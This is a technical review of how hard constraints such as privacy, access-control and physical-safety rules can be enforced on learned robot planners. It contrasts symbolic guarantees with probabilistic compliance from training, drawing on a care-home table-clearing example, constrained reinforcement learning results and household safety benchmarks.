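# Enforcing Hard Constraints on Learned Robot Planners: Certain Enforcement and Probable Compliance

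## What a learned robot planner is, and what it means to enforce a rule on it

A learned robot planner uses a trained neural network to choose a robot's actions. Such planners let one robot attempt many jobs in a home or a care facility, including jobs that nobody programmed step by step. The people who live with the robot also need it to follow certain rules, but a trained network on its own follows a rule only some of the time. Researchers who study hard constraints look for mechanisms that guarantee compliance, or at least reliably estimate how often the robot will comply.

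In *BlueSky*, Hemken, Jacob and colleagues (2024) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology give a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. A humanoid robot in a resident's room at a care home is told to clear the table, and it has a standing rule not to move private objects. On the table are dirty dishes, a newspaper and a diary. The robot may take the dishes, which belong to the care home, but must leave the diary. The newspaper is a doubtful case. It is personal property because the resident paid for it, but it contains nothing private, and the researchers would let the robot take it. A care worker could reasonably interpret the rule as forbidding that, and ChatGPT treated the newspaper inconsistently when the group tried it as a planner.

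A rule is a requirement stated in ordinary language, such as "Do not move private objects". A machine can check a rule only after someone has turned it into a constraint, which could be a logical formula over facts such as "the diary is personal", or a second neural network that classifies actions as permitted or forbidden. A hard constraint must hold at every step, even when breaking it would help the robot finish its task, so the robot may not nudge the diary aside to reach the last plate.

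Rules for such a robot can protect safety, security or privacy. Safety rules prevent physical harm. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog must not spill it on either. Security rules control who has access to what. In a scenario from *BlueSky* (Bayreuther, Jacob and colleagues, 2022), the robot may fetch pain relievers from the supply room only if the person asking has the right to medicine. *BlueSky* also includes a privacy rule that the robot may enter a resident's room only with the resident's permission and while the resident is there. Each rule requires different information to check. The drink rule requires speeds and distances, the medicine rule requires the speaker's identity, and the room rule requires knowing whether the resident has given permission and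 is present.

### States, actions, plans and motions

Engineers describe a robot at work by its state and its actions. The state $x_k$ at step $k$ covers whatever matters for what happens next, such as the joint angles, the grip on a plate and the position of the diary. The action $u_k$ is the command the robot carries out at that step. In the notation of Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, the next state is

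$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $f_k$ describes how the robot and its surroundings behave and $w_k$ stands for random disturbance, say a wet plate that slips. A control policy $\pi$ is the mapping from what the robot observes to its next action; in the simplest case, where the robot observes the whole state, $u_k = \pi_k(x_k)$.

A task plan is coarser. Bayreuther and colleagues write a task as a sequence of activities, each an action applied to one or more objects. Clearing the dishes might become [move to, table], [grasp, dishes], [move to, kitchen], [put down, dishes]. The robot carries out each step as a motion, which is a long series of joint commands. A task plan with no errors can still lead to a bad motion. For example, the robot's elbow may sweep the diary onto the floor during [grasp, dishes], even though that step doesn't involve the diary.

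This report discusses three kinds of planner. A symbolic planner is a program that finds a task plan by search and needs no training. It starts from an explicit description of the room, a goal, and a list of actions with their conditions and effects, then tries chains of actions until one reaches the goal.

A large language model can also write task plans, as a list of steps or as program code. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced in October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code.

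A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. Kadam and Parsa write its control policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own body, and $A_t$ is a chunk of the next $H$ actions, which the robot carries out before or while the network computes the next chunk. Some of these systems have two levels, where one network issues a subtask in words and another produces the motion. A checker that enforces a rule can read that subtask, but when a VLA goes straight from images to joint commands, it can check only the motion.

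None of these learned planners can do household tasks reliably yet, even in simulation. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained a single VLA for the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 100 simulated tasks that range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. It scored 0.392 on a scale where 1 means that every goal condition of every task is met. On 14 of the tasks, the team also tried an agent built on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.639 where the VLA scored 0.108. The team had picked those 14 because the agent did better on them in trials, so the gap doesn't show how the two would compare on the other 86. The score counts only goal conditions, so a robot that broke a rule along the way would lose points only if the breach also left a goal condition unmet.

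### Why designers want a robot that learns

An industrial arm on a production line can do few things, and its engineers can write down the permitted ones. A humanoid robot has no such natural limits. Bayreuther and colleagues point to ARMAR-6, a Karlsruhe robot with 28 degrees of freedom, meaning 28 independent ways to move, and argue that the limits on such a machine have to come from a specification as complex as its abilities. The number of cases multiplies with each factor the rules consider. In an invented example, a care home has 40 kinds of object, the robot can do 10 things with each, and five groups of people (residents, visitors, nurses, doctors and cleaners) may give it orders. That makes 40 × 10 × 5 = 2,000 cases to settle, or 12,000 if the answer also depends on which of six places the robot is in. Even then, the rules would not cover a new kind of object brought in by a visitor.

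Hemken and colleagues conclude that a system cannot be general-purpose if people must consider every action, object and rule. Some rules are made only after the robot arrives. Bayreuther and colleagues give the example of a doctor, a resident and the resident's relatives agreeing on a new diet that the robot must respect from then on. Physical contact is another reason to use learning. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes the usual models of tasks such as pushing, wiping and inserting as inaccurate or hard to obtain, and learning from data offers a way to avoid relying on them.

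Learning often requires exploration, in which the robot tries actions whose results it does not yet know. Someone who wants the diary left alone therefore has to worry about both training and later use. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward to optimise success in the task, gives no assurance that the robot will leave the diary alone in either period.

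### From certain enforcement to probable compliance

The Karlsruhe group began with a design that had no learned planner in it. Access control is the branch of computer security that settles who may do what with which resource, and in 2022 Bayreuther and colleagues proposed to merge it with task planning. Task planning establishes what the robot is able to do, access control what it is authorised to do, and a robot should act only where both agree. In their model a task $T$ made up of activities $T_1, \dots, T_n$ passes only if every activity passes:

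$$\text{allowed}(T) \Rightarrow \text{allowed}(T_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{allowed}(T_n).$$

Each check covers the person who gave the order as well as the robot. In a first implementation, the humanoid robot ARMAR-III was asked for medicine, found that the user lacked permission, and refused.

The 2022 proposal includes an example of a check that works correctly but doesn't achieve the rule's purpose. Suppose the robot may not hand pain relievers to a certain person. That person can tell the robot to put the box on a nearby table and then pick up the box themselves, without the robot doing anything forbidden. Bayreuther and colleagues suggest that constraints should also cover the state of the world after the task, so that medicine may not end up within reach of anyone who is denied it. The problems they left open include how often the robot should repeat its checks while people move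 about the room, and how it should make a new plan when a check fails partway through a task.

Hemken, Jacob and colleagues (2023), in *Poster*, later described this model as leaving robots unable even to "think about" forbidden behaviour. Taken literally, this means the search never considers a plan that contains a forbidden step. The 2022 text is more modest, since it leaves open how much planning should come before the check, and in its architecture the planner requests approval from a separate component.

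The poster also introduced the table with the diary and the problem's defining claim, that learning changes access control "from certain enforcement to probable observance". The 2024 paper repeats this claim and distinguishes between ensuring a constraint and observing one. A symbolic planner can *ensure* a constraint because its search discards every step that fails a written condition. A neural planner can only *observe* one, because it produces its plan in a single pass through the trained network. Training makes forbidden plans less likely, but nothing in that pass rules them out. On the slide for their 2023 presentation of *How To Raise a Robot*, Hemken, Jacob and colleagues compare the two approaches. Logical constraints are accurate and easy to change, but they take tedious manual work and do not scale. Neural constraints scale and need little manual work, but their accuracy is not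 guaranteed, and changing the rules may require retraining the network.

The contrast is sound if certain enforcement means a mechanism that makes a violation impossible as long as its stated assumptions hold. In the group's own symbolic version of the example, one assumption was that a person had correctly labelled the diary as personal and the newspaper and dishes as not personal. Had that person mixed up the diary and the newspaper, the planner would have carried off the diary without violating any constraint it could check. Probable compliance means behaviour that keeps a constraint only some of the time, with a frequency that people can estimate or bound. A robot with a learned planner can still have certain enforcement, because engineers can put a separate mechanism around the network. Hemken and colleagues themselves recommend a hybrid for critical rules.

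### Three levels of firmness

Robot-learning research distinguishes more levels of enforcement than certain and probable. Brunke and colleagues express a constraint as a function $c$ that is zero or negative when the robot satisfies the constraint and positive when it violates it. For the diary, $c$ could be how far the diary has moved, in centimetres, minus a 1 cm tolerance for measurement error. A shift of 0.4 cm gives $c = -0.6$, which is acceptable, and a shift of 3 cm gives $c = 2$, which is a violation.

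At the strongest level the constraint holds always:

$$c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } k = 0, \dots, N.$$

One level down, it holds with probability at least $p$:

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p.$$

This formula applies to each step separately, and small risks add up. If every step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, then 1,000 steps in a row are all safe with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37 per cent. At ten steps a second, that is less than two minutes of work. Mestres and colleagues therefore set the limit on the whole episode and require that the state stay in a permitted set $C$ from start to finish with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

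$$\Pr\big(x_t \in C \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

To get 99 per cent over those 1,000 steps, each one would have to be safe with probability of about 0.99999.

At the weakest level the designers only encourage the robot to keep the constraint. One way to do so is a penalty. Suppose a cleared plate earns 10 points and each centimetre of movement of the diary costs 3. Pushing the diary 2 cm to get at a plate then brings in 10 − 6 = 4 points, and a well-trained control policy will push it. The other way is to limit the expected total cost over an episode:

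$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k, w_k)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $c$ is a cost, for example 1 for each touch of the diary and 0 otherwise. A learning problem that maximises reward under such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a very common form of safe reinforcement learning. Brunke and colleagues class it as encouragement because very different behaviour can produce the same average. If the limit is an average of 0.1 touches per episode, a robot that touches the diary once in every tenth episode meets it and leaves the diary untouched in 90 per cent of episodes. A robot that touches the diary ten times in one episode out of a hundred also meets the limit, but leaves the diary untouched in 99 per cent of episodes.

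Even a guarantee that a rule "always" holds depends on a model. The formula at the strongest level refers to the true state and behaviour of the world, but a proof can use only the engineers' description of them. Brunke and colleagues state that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions built into the problem, and their own framework assumes that the robot can measure its state and leaves perception aside. If engineers prove that the arm stays 5 cm away from the diary, but the camera misjudges the diary's position by 8 cm, the diary may still fall even though the proof is correct. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes asking of any such system which violations are provably impossible and which are merely unlikely.

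Even with accurate measurements, a robot can obey its constraint and still damage the object the constraint is meant to protect. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps clear of the pitcher, as its constraint requires, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. On the care-home table, moving a newspaper with one corner under the diary would drag the diary along in the same way. Tsai and colleagues also name two conditions for this kind of protection. Other components may fail but must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism, and the robot must still have enough information, time and control to do something safe. If someone slides the diary under a descending hand at the last moment, the second condition may no longer hold, and the robot can then only limit the damage.

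## Why training produces a compliance rate and not a guarantee

Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs come close to a set of good examples or earn a high score. The trained network gives acceptable outputs for most inputs that resemble its training data, but no step in training rules out a forbidden output for any particular input. Engineers can measure how often the robot keeps a rule and usually raise that figure, but several causes keep it below 100 per cent.

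### Obedient examples are not enough

In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot model fine-tuned only on demonstrations that stay within joint limits will stay within them too. They used a simulated two-armed robot in four tasks, including placing a shoe and hanging up a mug. For each task, they set the limits of each of the 12 arm joints to its lowest and highest positions in the demonstrations, so every demonstration was within the limits. They then fine-tuned two pretrained models on these demonstrations and ran them in the same kind of scenes. The models were π0.5, a VLA, and Fast-WAM, which during training also learns to predict how the scene will change.

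π0.5 kept all its joints within the limits at 51 per cent of steps, and Fast-WAM at 23 per cent. Both completed most of their tasks anyway. Fast-WAM succeeded every time at lifting a pot while staying inside the limits at only 15 per cent of steps, so a success rate alone would have hidden the problem completely.

The figures probably make the behaviour look worse than it was. A step counts as safe only if all 12 joints are within their limits. If the joints erred independently, an overall rate of 51 per cent would mean each was within its limits about 95 per cent of the time. The limits also sit exactly at the edge of the demonstrated behaviour, and many of them are zero. A network that imitates a joint position of zero with small errors in both directions will land below zero about half the time, and a miss of a thousandth of a radian counts as much as a large one. Still, a hard constraint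 allows no misses, and the network often broke the limits even though its training examples never did. Ma and colleagues attribute this to imperfect fitting, random error in generating the motion, and drift away from the conditions in the training data. To fix it, they build the limits into the network.

Besides fitting error, which affects situations the data cover, some situations never appear in the data. Suppose the diary lies open under a plate in one table-clearing out of 2,000, and the robot learns from 1,000 recordings. The chance that none of the recordings contains this case is $(1 - 1/2000)^{1000}$, or about 61 per cent. A care home that clears 60 tables a day will encounter it about once a month.

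Networks that decide on permissions have the same weakness. Deep-learning-based access control replaces written permissions with a network trained on logs of past decisions and on data about users and resources. Hemken and colleagues cite a precision (the share of positive decisions that are correct) of about 0.9 for such a system in a test with mobile phone apps. If a positive decision means "allowed", the system should have refused about one in ten of the requests it allowed. That error rate may be tolerable for suggesting permissions to an administrator, but it would hardly be tolerable for handing out medicine.

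### Random sampling

Many learned planners generate their outputs partly at random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks from the likely ones. π0.5 and Fast-WAM use a method called flow matching, which starts from a block of random numbers the size of a chunk of actions. The network then shifts these numbers in small steps until they resemble demonstrated actions. Different random starts lead to different motions, and some can cross a limit that most stay within.

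In early tests in 2023, Hemken and colleagues in the Karlsruhe group told ChatGPT 3.5 to act as a symbolic planner, remove as many objects as possible from the table, and leave alone anything it would consider personal. They report that in every run it moved the dishes to the kitchen and left the diary as too personal to touch, but it moved the newspaper only in some runs. They explain that when two continuations of the text are about equally probable, sampling can choose different ones in different runs.

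The sample plan they printed has another defect. It marks the newspaper and the diary as objects to leave alone, sends the dishes to the kitchen, and then ends by moving "any remaining objects" elsewhere in the room, when only the newspaper and the diary remained. A robot that followed the plan literally would have broken the plan's own rule. In the group's 2024 test, ChatGPT 4 consistently left both objects where they were.

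Engineers can switch off sampling in a language model by always taking the most probable continuation. The robot then treats the newspaper the same way whenever it receives exactly the same input. However, that treatment may be wrong every time, and slightly different wording or a slightly different scene can still change the decision.

### Objectives that limit an average

Reinforcement learning can include the rule in the training objective instead of relying on examples that obey it. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) did this with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which limits the expected cost. It started from SPOC, a VLA that had learned household tasks by imitation in simulated homes, and trained it further on three simulated tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one, which combines the other two.

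During training, a program recorded a cost of 1 for each instance of five kinds of unsafe behaviour. The robot incurred a cost if it

- collided or got stuck in a tight corner,
- hit an obstacle that it had seen earlier but no longer had in view,
- disturbed fragile things near its target,
- knocked down a precariously placed object, or
- touched dangerous equipment, such as a stove that was on.

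With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $c_t$ for the cost, the problem for a single cost is

$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later events count for less. *SafeVLA* uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so in this formula a collision at step 200 counts about 13 per cent as much as one at the start ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). Many CMDPs for short tasks leave out the discount.

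Neural networks learn by small adjustments that lower a single number, and a separate limit does not fit that procedure directly. The Lagrangian form folds the limit into the number by giving each unit of cost a price $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_r(\theta) + \lambda\,(J_c(\theta) - d)\big].$$

Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts $\theta$ to earn more reward and incur less cost at the current price. The other adjusts the price:

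$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\theta_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the average cost is above the limit, the price rises. If it is below, the price falls.

Zhang and colleagues based their limit on FLaRe, a version of the same model that reinforcement learning had trained for task success only. FLaRe settled at a cost of about 11.6 per episode on the task of finding an object, and they set $d$ at a fifth of that, about 2.3. Their penalty weight started at 0.001, with $\alpha = 0.035$. At a cost of 11.6, one update raises the weight by 0.035 × (11.6 − 2.3), or about 0.33. Once the cost has fallen to 1.9, each update lowers the weight by about 0.014, even though violations remain, because the method aims for a limit above zero. The learner then faces less pressure to avoid violations and can use the slack to finish more tasks.

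The table gives the mean violation cost per episode, with the task success rate in brackets. The fixed-penalty version multiplies safety costs by a constant weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

| Training | Find an object | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only (FLaRe) | 12.4 (82%) | 7.1 (91%) | 43.4 (61%) |
| Fixed penalty | 4.8 (75%) | 7.5 (92%) | 18.2 (45%) |
| *SafeVLA* | 1.9 (87%) | 0.4 (93%) | 8.1 (64%) |

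This is a large gain, and it did not reduce task success. The adjustable penalty also did better than the fixed one on all three tasks. But the robot still averaged about eight units of cost per fetching episode. A fifth of FLaRe's cost on that task is about 8.7, so the robot was slightly below the kind of limit its designers had set.

Mean cost is a poor measure of how many episodes pass without any violation. A robot that touches the diary once in every ten episodes exactly meets a limit of 0.1 touches per episode, so the limit does not push training to reduce the rate further. Because touches come in whole numbers, the share of episodes with at least one touch cannot exceed the mean number of touches. A mean of 0.1 therefore leaves at least 90 per cent of episodes without a violation, and the 0.37 that *SafeVLA* reached for picking up leaves at least 63 per cent. If the mean is above 1,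 as with an average of 1.9, every episode could contain a violation.

Designers could set the limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, an average of exactly zero would mean that violations have probability zero, which in theory is a hard constraint. In practice, the learner estimates the average from a finite number of episodes and would miss a rare violation that did not occur in them. The weight on the penalty would also rise after every violation and never fall, which could push the robot towards doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried a limit of 10 per cent of FLaRe's cost instead of 20, which reduced violations further but also reduced task success somewhat. Other learning methods limit the probability of any violation in an episode, which is closer to what the resident wants but still allows some chance of a violation.

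### From one action to a whole run

If errors are independent, a planner that complies on 99.9 per cent of its actions will complete only about 37 per cent of 1,000-action runs without a violation. At 99.99 per cent compliance, the share rises to about 90 per cent, and at 99 per cent it falls to about 0.004 per cent.

Real errors are rarely independent, so the share of clean runs, those with no violations, can be higher or lower than independence would predict. At 99.9 per cent compliance, a run of 1,000 actions contains one violation on average. If violations come in bursts of ten, a burst occurs in about one run out of ten, and roughly 90 per cent of runs are clean. If all the violations fall in one run out of a thousand, 99.9 per cent of runs are clean. But if each run contains exactly one violation, perhaps because every run includes the same awkward reach past the diary, no run is clean.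 The rate per action is the same in all these cases, so anyone judging the robot also needs to know what share of runs contain a violation.

A learned planner's errors are likely to come in bursts because the cause of an error often persists from one step to the next. In a sample log in *SafeVLA*, a robot looking for a bed repeatedly drives into the same door, adding to the cost each time. A robot that mistakes the diary for a magazine will probably keep doing so while the light and camera angle stay the same. If a hundred care homes use copies of one network, a situation that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. Using a second copy to check the first therefore helps less than an independent check would.

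### Unfamiliar situations

A compliance rate describes only the situations in which it was measured. In 2024, Hemken and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4 on a changed version of an old puzzle. In the original, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The goat has to cross first because it cannot be left with either of the others. The researchers replaced the wolf with a pig and stated that both animals would eat the cabbage, so the cabbage has to cross first. ChatGPT 4 repeated the new condition correctly but took the goat across first, leaving the pig with the cabbage. The researchers attribute this to the familiar solution, which was probably common in the training data. The test is dated, but a robot planner in a care home could make the same kind of mistake when a scene looks routine but differs in the detail that matters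 for the rule.

*SafeVLA* includes a more systematic test, which changed the colours, lighting and materials in the simulated homes after training. New colours raised the mean cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 3.1, above the limit of 2.3 that the robot had met in training. For picking up an object, new colours raised the cost from 0.37 to 1.82, but changing colours, lighting and materials together raised it only to 0.41. Even the higher costs are well below those of FLaRe under normal conditions, so most of what the robot had learned carried over. But the results are so uneven that it is hard to predict whether a given change, such as a new tablecloth, will make no difference or undo much of the improvement.

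### Changing a rule after training

Suppose a doctor changes a resident's diet after the robot has started work, and the engineers retrain the network with examples of the new diet. The weights that store the diet also help store the rule to leave the diary alone. The new examples contain no diary, so nothing in this training discourages changes that weaken that rule. The abrupt loss of earlier learning during new training is called catastrophic forgetting.

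Hemken and colleagues note that researchers have worked for more than thirty years on preserving what a network has learned when it is retrained, without finding a general solution for artificial networks. One method for learned access control retrains the network in small steps, using only data about the permission that has changed. This is meant to leave the other permissions as they were, but the method cannot guarantee it. A survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) in *Physical AI* still lists retaining earlier capabilities during adaptation among the field's open challenges.

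Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. They then have to keep examples for every rule and measure compliance with all the rules again after each change. With 50 rules and one change a month, that makes 600 measurements a year. In a symbolic planner, editing the line about the diet doesn't change the line about the diary.

People can add a new rule to a language model's prompt instead of retraining the model. The weights stay the same, so the model loses nothing it learned earlier. Compliance then depends on how reliably the model applies the written rule while it plans.

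### How newer models do

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 243 household tasks in a text simulator, with an average of about 12 potential hazards per scene. The hazards included a metal spoon left inside a microwave and a stove burner still on at the end of the task. The models received a complete and correct description of the room, so poor perception cannot explain their failures. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Gemini-3-pro, caused no hazard in 37 per cent of tasks, whether or not it completed them. Adding general safety guidelines to the prompt raised this to 70 per cent. Also adding examples of safe plans and asking the model to check its own plan raised it to 85 per cent, but the model both completed the task and avoided every hazard in only 78 per cent.

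The same models were much better at judging single actions. GPT-5-mini recognised 97 per cent of unsafe actions but produced hazard-free plans in at most 70 per cent of tasks. Farag and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply their safety knowledge over a long plan. Some of the gap is probably due to errors compounding across hazards. If GPT-5-mini caught each of 12 hazards independently at its rate for single actions, it would produce hazard-free plans in 73 per cent of tasks ($0.974^{12}$), which is close to the measured figure. This estimate is rough and fits other models less well. For Qwen3-32B, it predicts 36 per cent, but the measured figure was 51 per cent.

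In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that withholds the rules and tests whether training has taught the model to notice danger unprompted. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or by shutting it in a drawer, where the child is less likely to reach it. The researchers ran 23 models on 1,044 tasks chosen for their difficulty. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview failed to find a workable plan in only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but about 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, with 81 per cent of its workable plans safe.

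Larger models did not close this gap. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 27 percentage points in planning ability but only 4.5 points in the tendency to avoid danger. Three proprietary reasoning models scored well above the rest, which suggests that the training method matters more than size. Breaches of privacy and social norms were especially hard to recognise. They made up 16 per cent of the tasks in which all seven models on a test panel avoided the danger, and 43 per cent of those in which all seven failed. The researchers point out that a collision or a spill produces a change that sensors can detect, while a breach of privacy usually does not.

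The closest match to the diary is a test by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* They showed 12 vision-language models a simulated scene in which a person hides an object and says it should stay private. Someone who doesn't know this then gives a broad order, such as moving everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model has to select all the suitable actions from a list of three, one of which handles the private object. The best model, gemini-3.1-pro, selected exactly the two suitable actions in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for random choice. Not all of the other 49 per cent are violations, since a model also fails if it leaves out a permitted action.

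The form of the rule also affects compliance. *SENTINEL* (2025) compared plain-language safety advice with rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually hold. The formal rules gave more consistent gains but sometimes reduced task success. Most failures involved conditional prohibitions. The care-home rule against entering a room unless the resident is present and has agreed is one. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) adds that small models and models with little time to compute typically do worse, which is a problem for robots that must respond quickly.

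Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, and their successors probably score higher. Google DeepMind (2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots that it described in July 2026. Newer models can still behave erratically. *LEASH* (2026) covers planners as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but excluded GPT-6 Luna from trials with a physical arm because the model had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary tests. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that detect people entering the robot's working area and stop, but adds that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

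### What training does well

Training can cover rules that nobody knows how to write down. No document lists everything that a resident might regard as private, and what counts as private depends on the person, the object and the occasion. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the commonsense constraints of places where people live and work as "innumerable". Hemken and colleagues value language models here because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people treat each other's belongings. Their diary test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the prompt stated that the diary almost certainly contained very private information. The newspaper test is better evidence, because the model had to weigh ownership against content from a prompt that did not give the answer. It usually chose the more cautious option.

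A trained habit can also persist when the robot is failing at its task. *SafeVLA* tested robots with unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success practically impossible. FLaRe kept colliding with things and reached a mean cost of 72, while the robot trained with a cost limit reached 2.2 and tended to explore carefully for a while and then stop. Violations of five kinds that had not been part of the training, such as making an object fall, also dropped from 11.1 to 0.5. This drop shows less generalization than it appears to, because the original five kinds already covered at least 95 per cent of the new violations.

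Better training also makes other safety mechanisms more effective. Suppose a separate checker stops 99 per cent of violations, whichever robot causes them. On the task of finding an object, FLaRe has 12.4 violations per episode, so the checker steps in about 12 times and misses one violation every eight episodes. *SafeVLA* has 1.9, so the checker steps in about twice and misses one every 54 episodes. Each intervention can also interrupt the task or leave the robot where its plan no longer works, so a robot that seldom needs correcting clears more of the table.

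## Writing the rules down and deciding which must never be broken

Even a well-trained robot needs a separate check for the rules that matter most, and someone has to write the constraints for that check. To turn "Do not move private objects" into a constraint, they have to decide which objects are private and whether nudging one counts as moving it. The form of the constraint determines which violations the check can catch.

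### Three rules in three forms

For the diary, Hemken and colleagues used PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which engineers describe a task to a symbolic planner. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot may take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Reduced to its essentials, their action for clearing the table looks like this:

```
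(:action clear_away
  :parameters (?r - robot ?item - object ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?from) (at ?item ?from) (non_personal ?item))
  :effect (and (at ?item ?to) (not (at ?item ?from))))
```

The question marks introduce variables. The robot and the item must be in the same place, and the item must be labeled `non_personal`. The planner can set `?item` to the dishes but not to the diary, so none of its plans uses this action on the diary.

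The precondition applies only to this action. If the robot can also wipe the table, which may push things aside, the wiping action needs the same precondition. Hemken and colleagues also include the diary in the goal, which requires every personal object to be on the table at the end and every other object to be gone. That goal would not be enough without the precondition, because a robot could carry the diary out of the room, wipe the table and bring the diary back.

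The wording of the label matters too. PDDL normally treats a fact that nobody has listed as false. If a visitor leaves a letter and nobody labels it, the robot leaves it alone because it lacks the label `non_personal`. If the engineers had written "not personal" as the condition, the robot would take the letter away. The cautious wording has a drawback in this example, since the goal covers only objects with one label or the other. With an unlabelled letter on the table, no plan can reach the goal, so the dirty dishes stay too.

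A rule about medicine often depends on the order of events, which engineers can describe in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a run, meaning the whole sequence of steps that the robot and its surroundings go through. Suppose a nurse must confirm that someone may have pain relievers before the robot hands any over:

$$\neg\text{handOver}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{confirmed}$$

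The sign $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathsf{W}$ is the operator "weak until". Together they mean that the robot must not hand over the medicine before the first confirmation, and must never hand it over if no confirmation comes.

This formula has a gap, because one confirmation in the morning opens the way for every later hand-over. A second formula closes it:

$$\Box\big(\text{handOver} \rightarrow \bigcirc(\neg\text{handOver}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{confirmed})\big)$$

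$\Box$ means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and $\bigcirc$ means "from the next step". Under the second formula, the robot has to wait for a new confirmation after each hand-over. If the nurse confirms once, at step 2, and the robot hands over one box at step 3 and another at step 7, the run satisfies the first formula but violates the second. LTL also has the operator $\Diamond$, which means "eventually". For example, $\Diamond\,\text{returned}$ means that the robot must bring back a pair of glasses at some point.

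A rule about a hot drink concerns every instant of a motion, and engineers can express it as a set of permitted states. Let $v$ be the speed of the cup in metres per second and $d$ its distance in metres from the nearest person. With invented limits, the set could be

$$C = \{x : v(x) \le 0.2 \ \text{ or } \ d(x) \ge 1\}.$$

A cup moving at 0.5 metres per second is allowed to pass 1.5 metres from a person, but not 0.8 metres. The robot must stay in $C$ while it carries the drink. The same form of constraint also covers the diary. If the permitted states are those in which the diary lies where the resident left it, an elbow that sweeps it off the table violates the constraint, even though the PDDL precondition never applies. The robot must look ahead to stay in such a set. A fast cup 1.01 metres from a person is still in $C$, but the robot may be unable to slow it down in time, so methods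 that correct motions use a smaller safe set.

### Conditions that change while the robot works

A planner checks preconditions when it makes the plan, but the facts may change before the robot finishes. For example, a rule may allow the robot in a resident's room only with permission and while the resident is there. If the resident is present when a ten-minute clean begins but leaves after three minutes, the robot breaks the rule by spending the remaining seven minutes alone in the room, even though the precondition held.

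Activity-centric access control is an attempt to cover such cases. Gupta and Sandhu (2021), in *Towards Activity-Centric Access Control for Smart Collaborative Ecosystems*, start from the observation that devices do things for a stretch of time, such as spraying a field for an hour. Permission should then depend on what related devices and people are doing. A rule in their notation names an operation, whoever requests it and the activity that it starts, followed by up to four kinds of condition. For the care-home room, these might be:

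- a pre-condition about earlier events (the robot has knocked),
- a current condition about what is going on now (the resident is in the room),
- a contextual condition about outside data (the care record contains permission for this time of day), and
- a resulting condition about what must follow (the robot's camera stops recording).

Gupta and Sandhu take their examples from homes, farms and factories. In one, a robotic arm must stop when a sensor on the production belt detects vibration. They also allow limits on how often something may happen, and they distinguish aborting an activity from pausing it.

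When Hemken and colleagues carried this scheme over to PDDL, only two of its four types of condition fitted directly. Pre-conditions became PDDL preconditions, and resulting conditions became effects. Contextual conditions need an extension that lets the planner query outside data, and current conditions need one for actions that take time and can be interrupted. Without such extensions, engineers could split the cleaning into ten one-minute actions and check before each, which would limit the robot's time alone in the room to about a minute. Any interruption also needs a fallback action. For example, a robot carrying a stack of plates has to set them down before it leaves.

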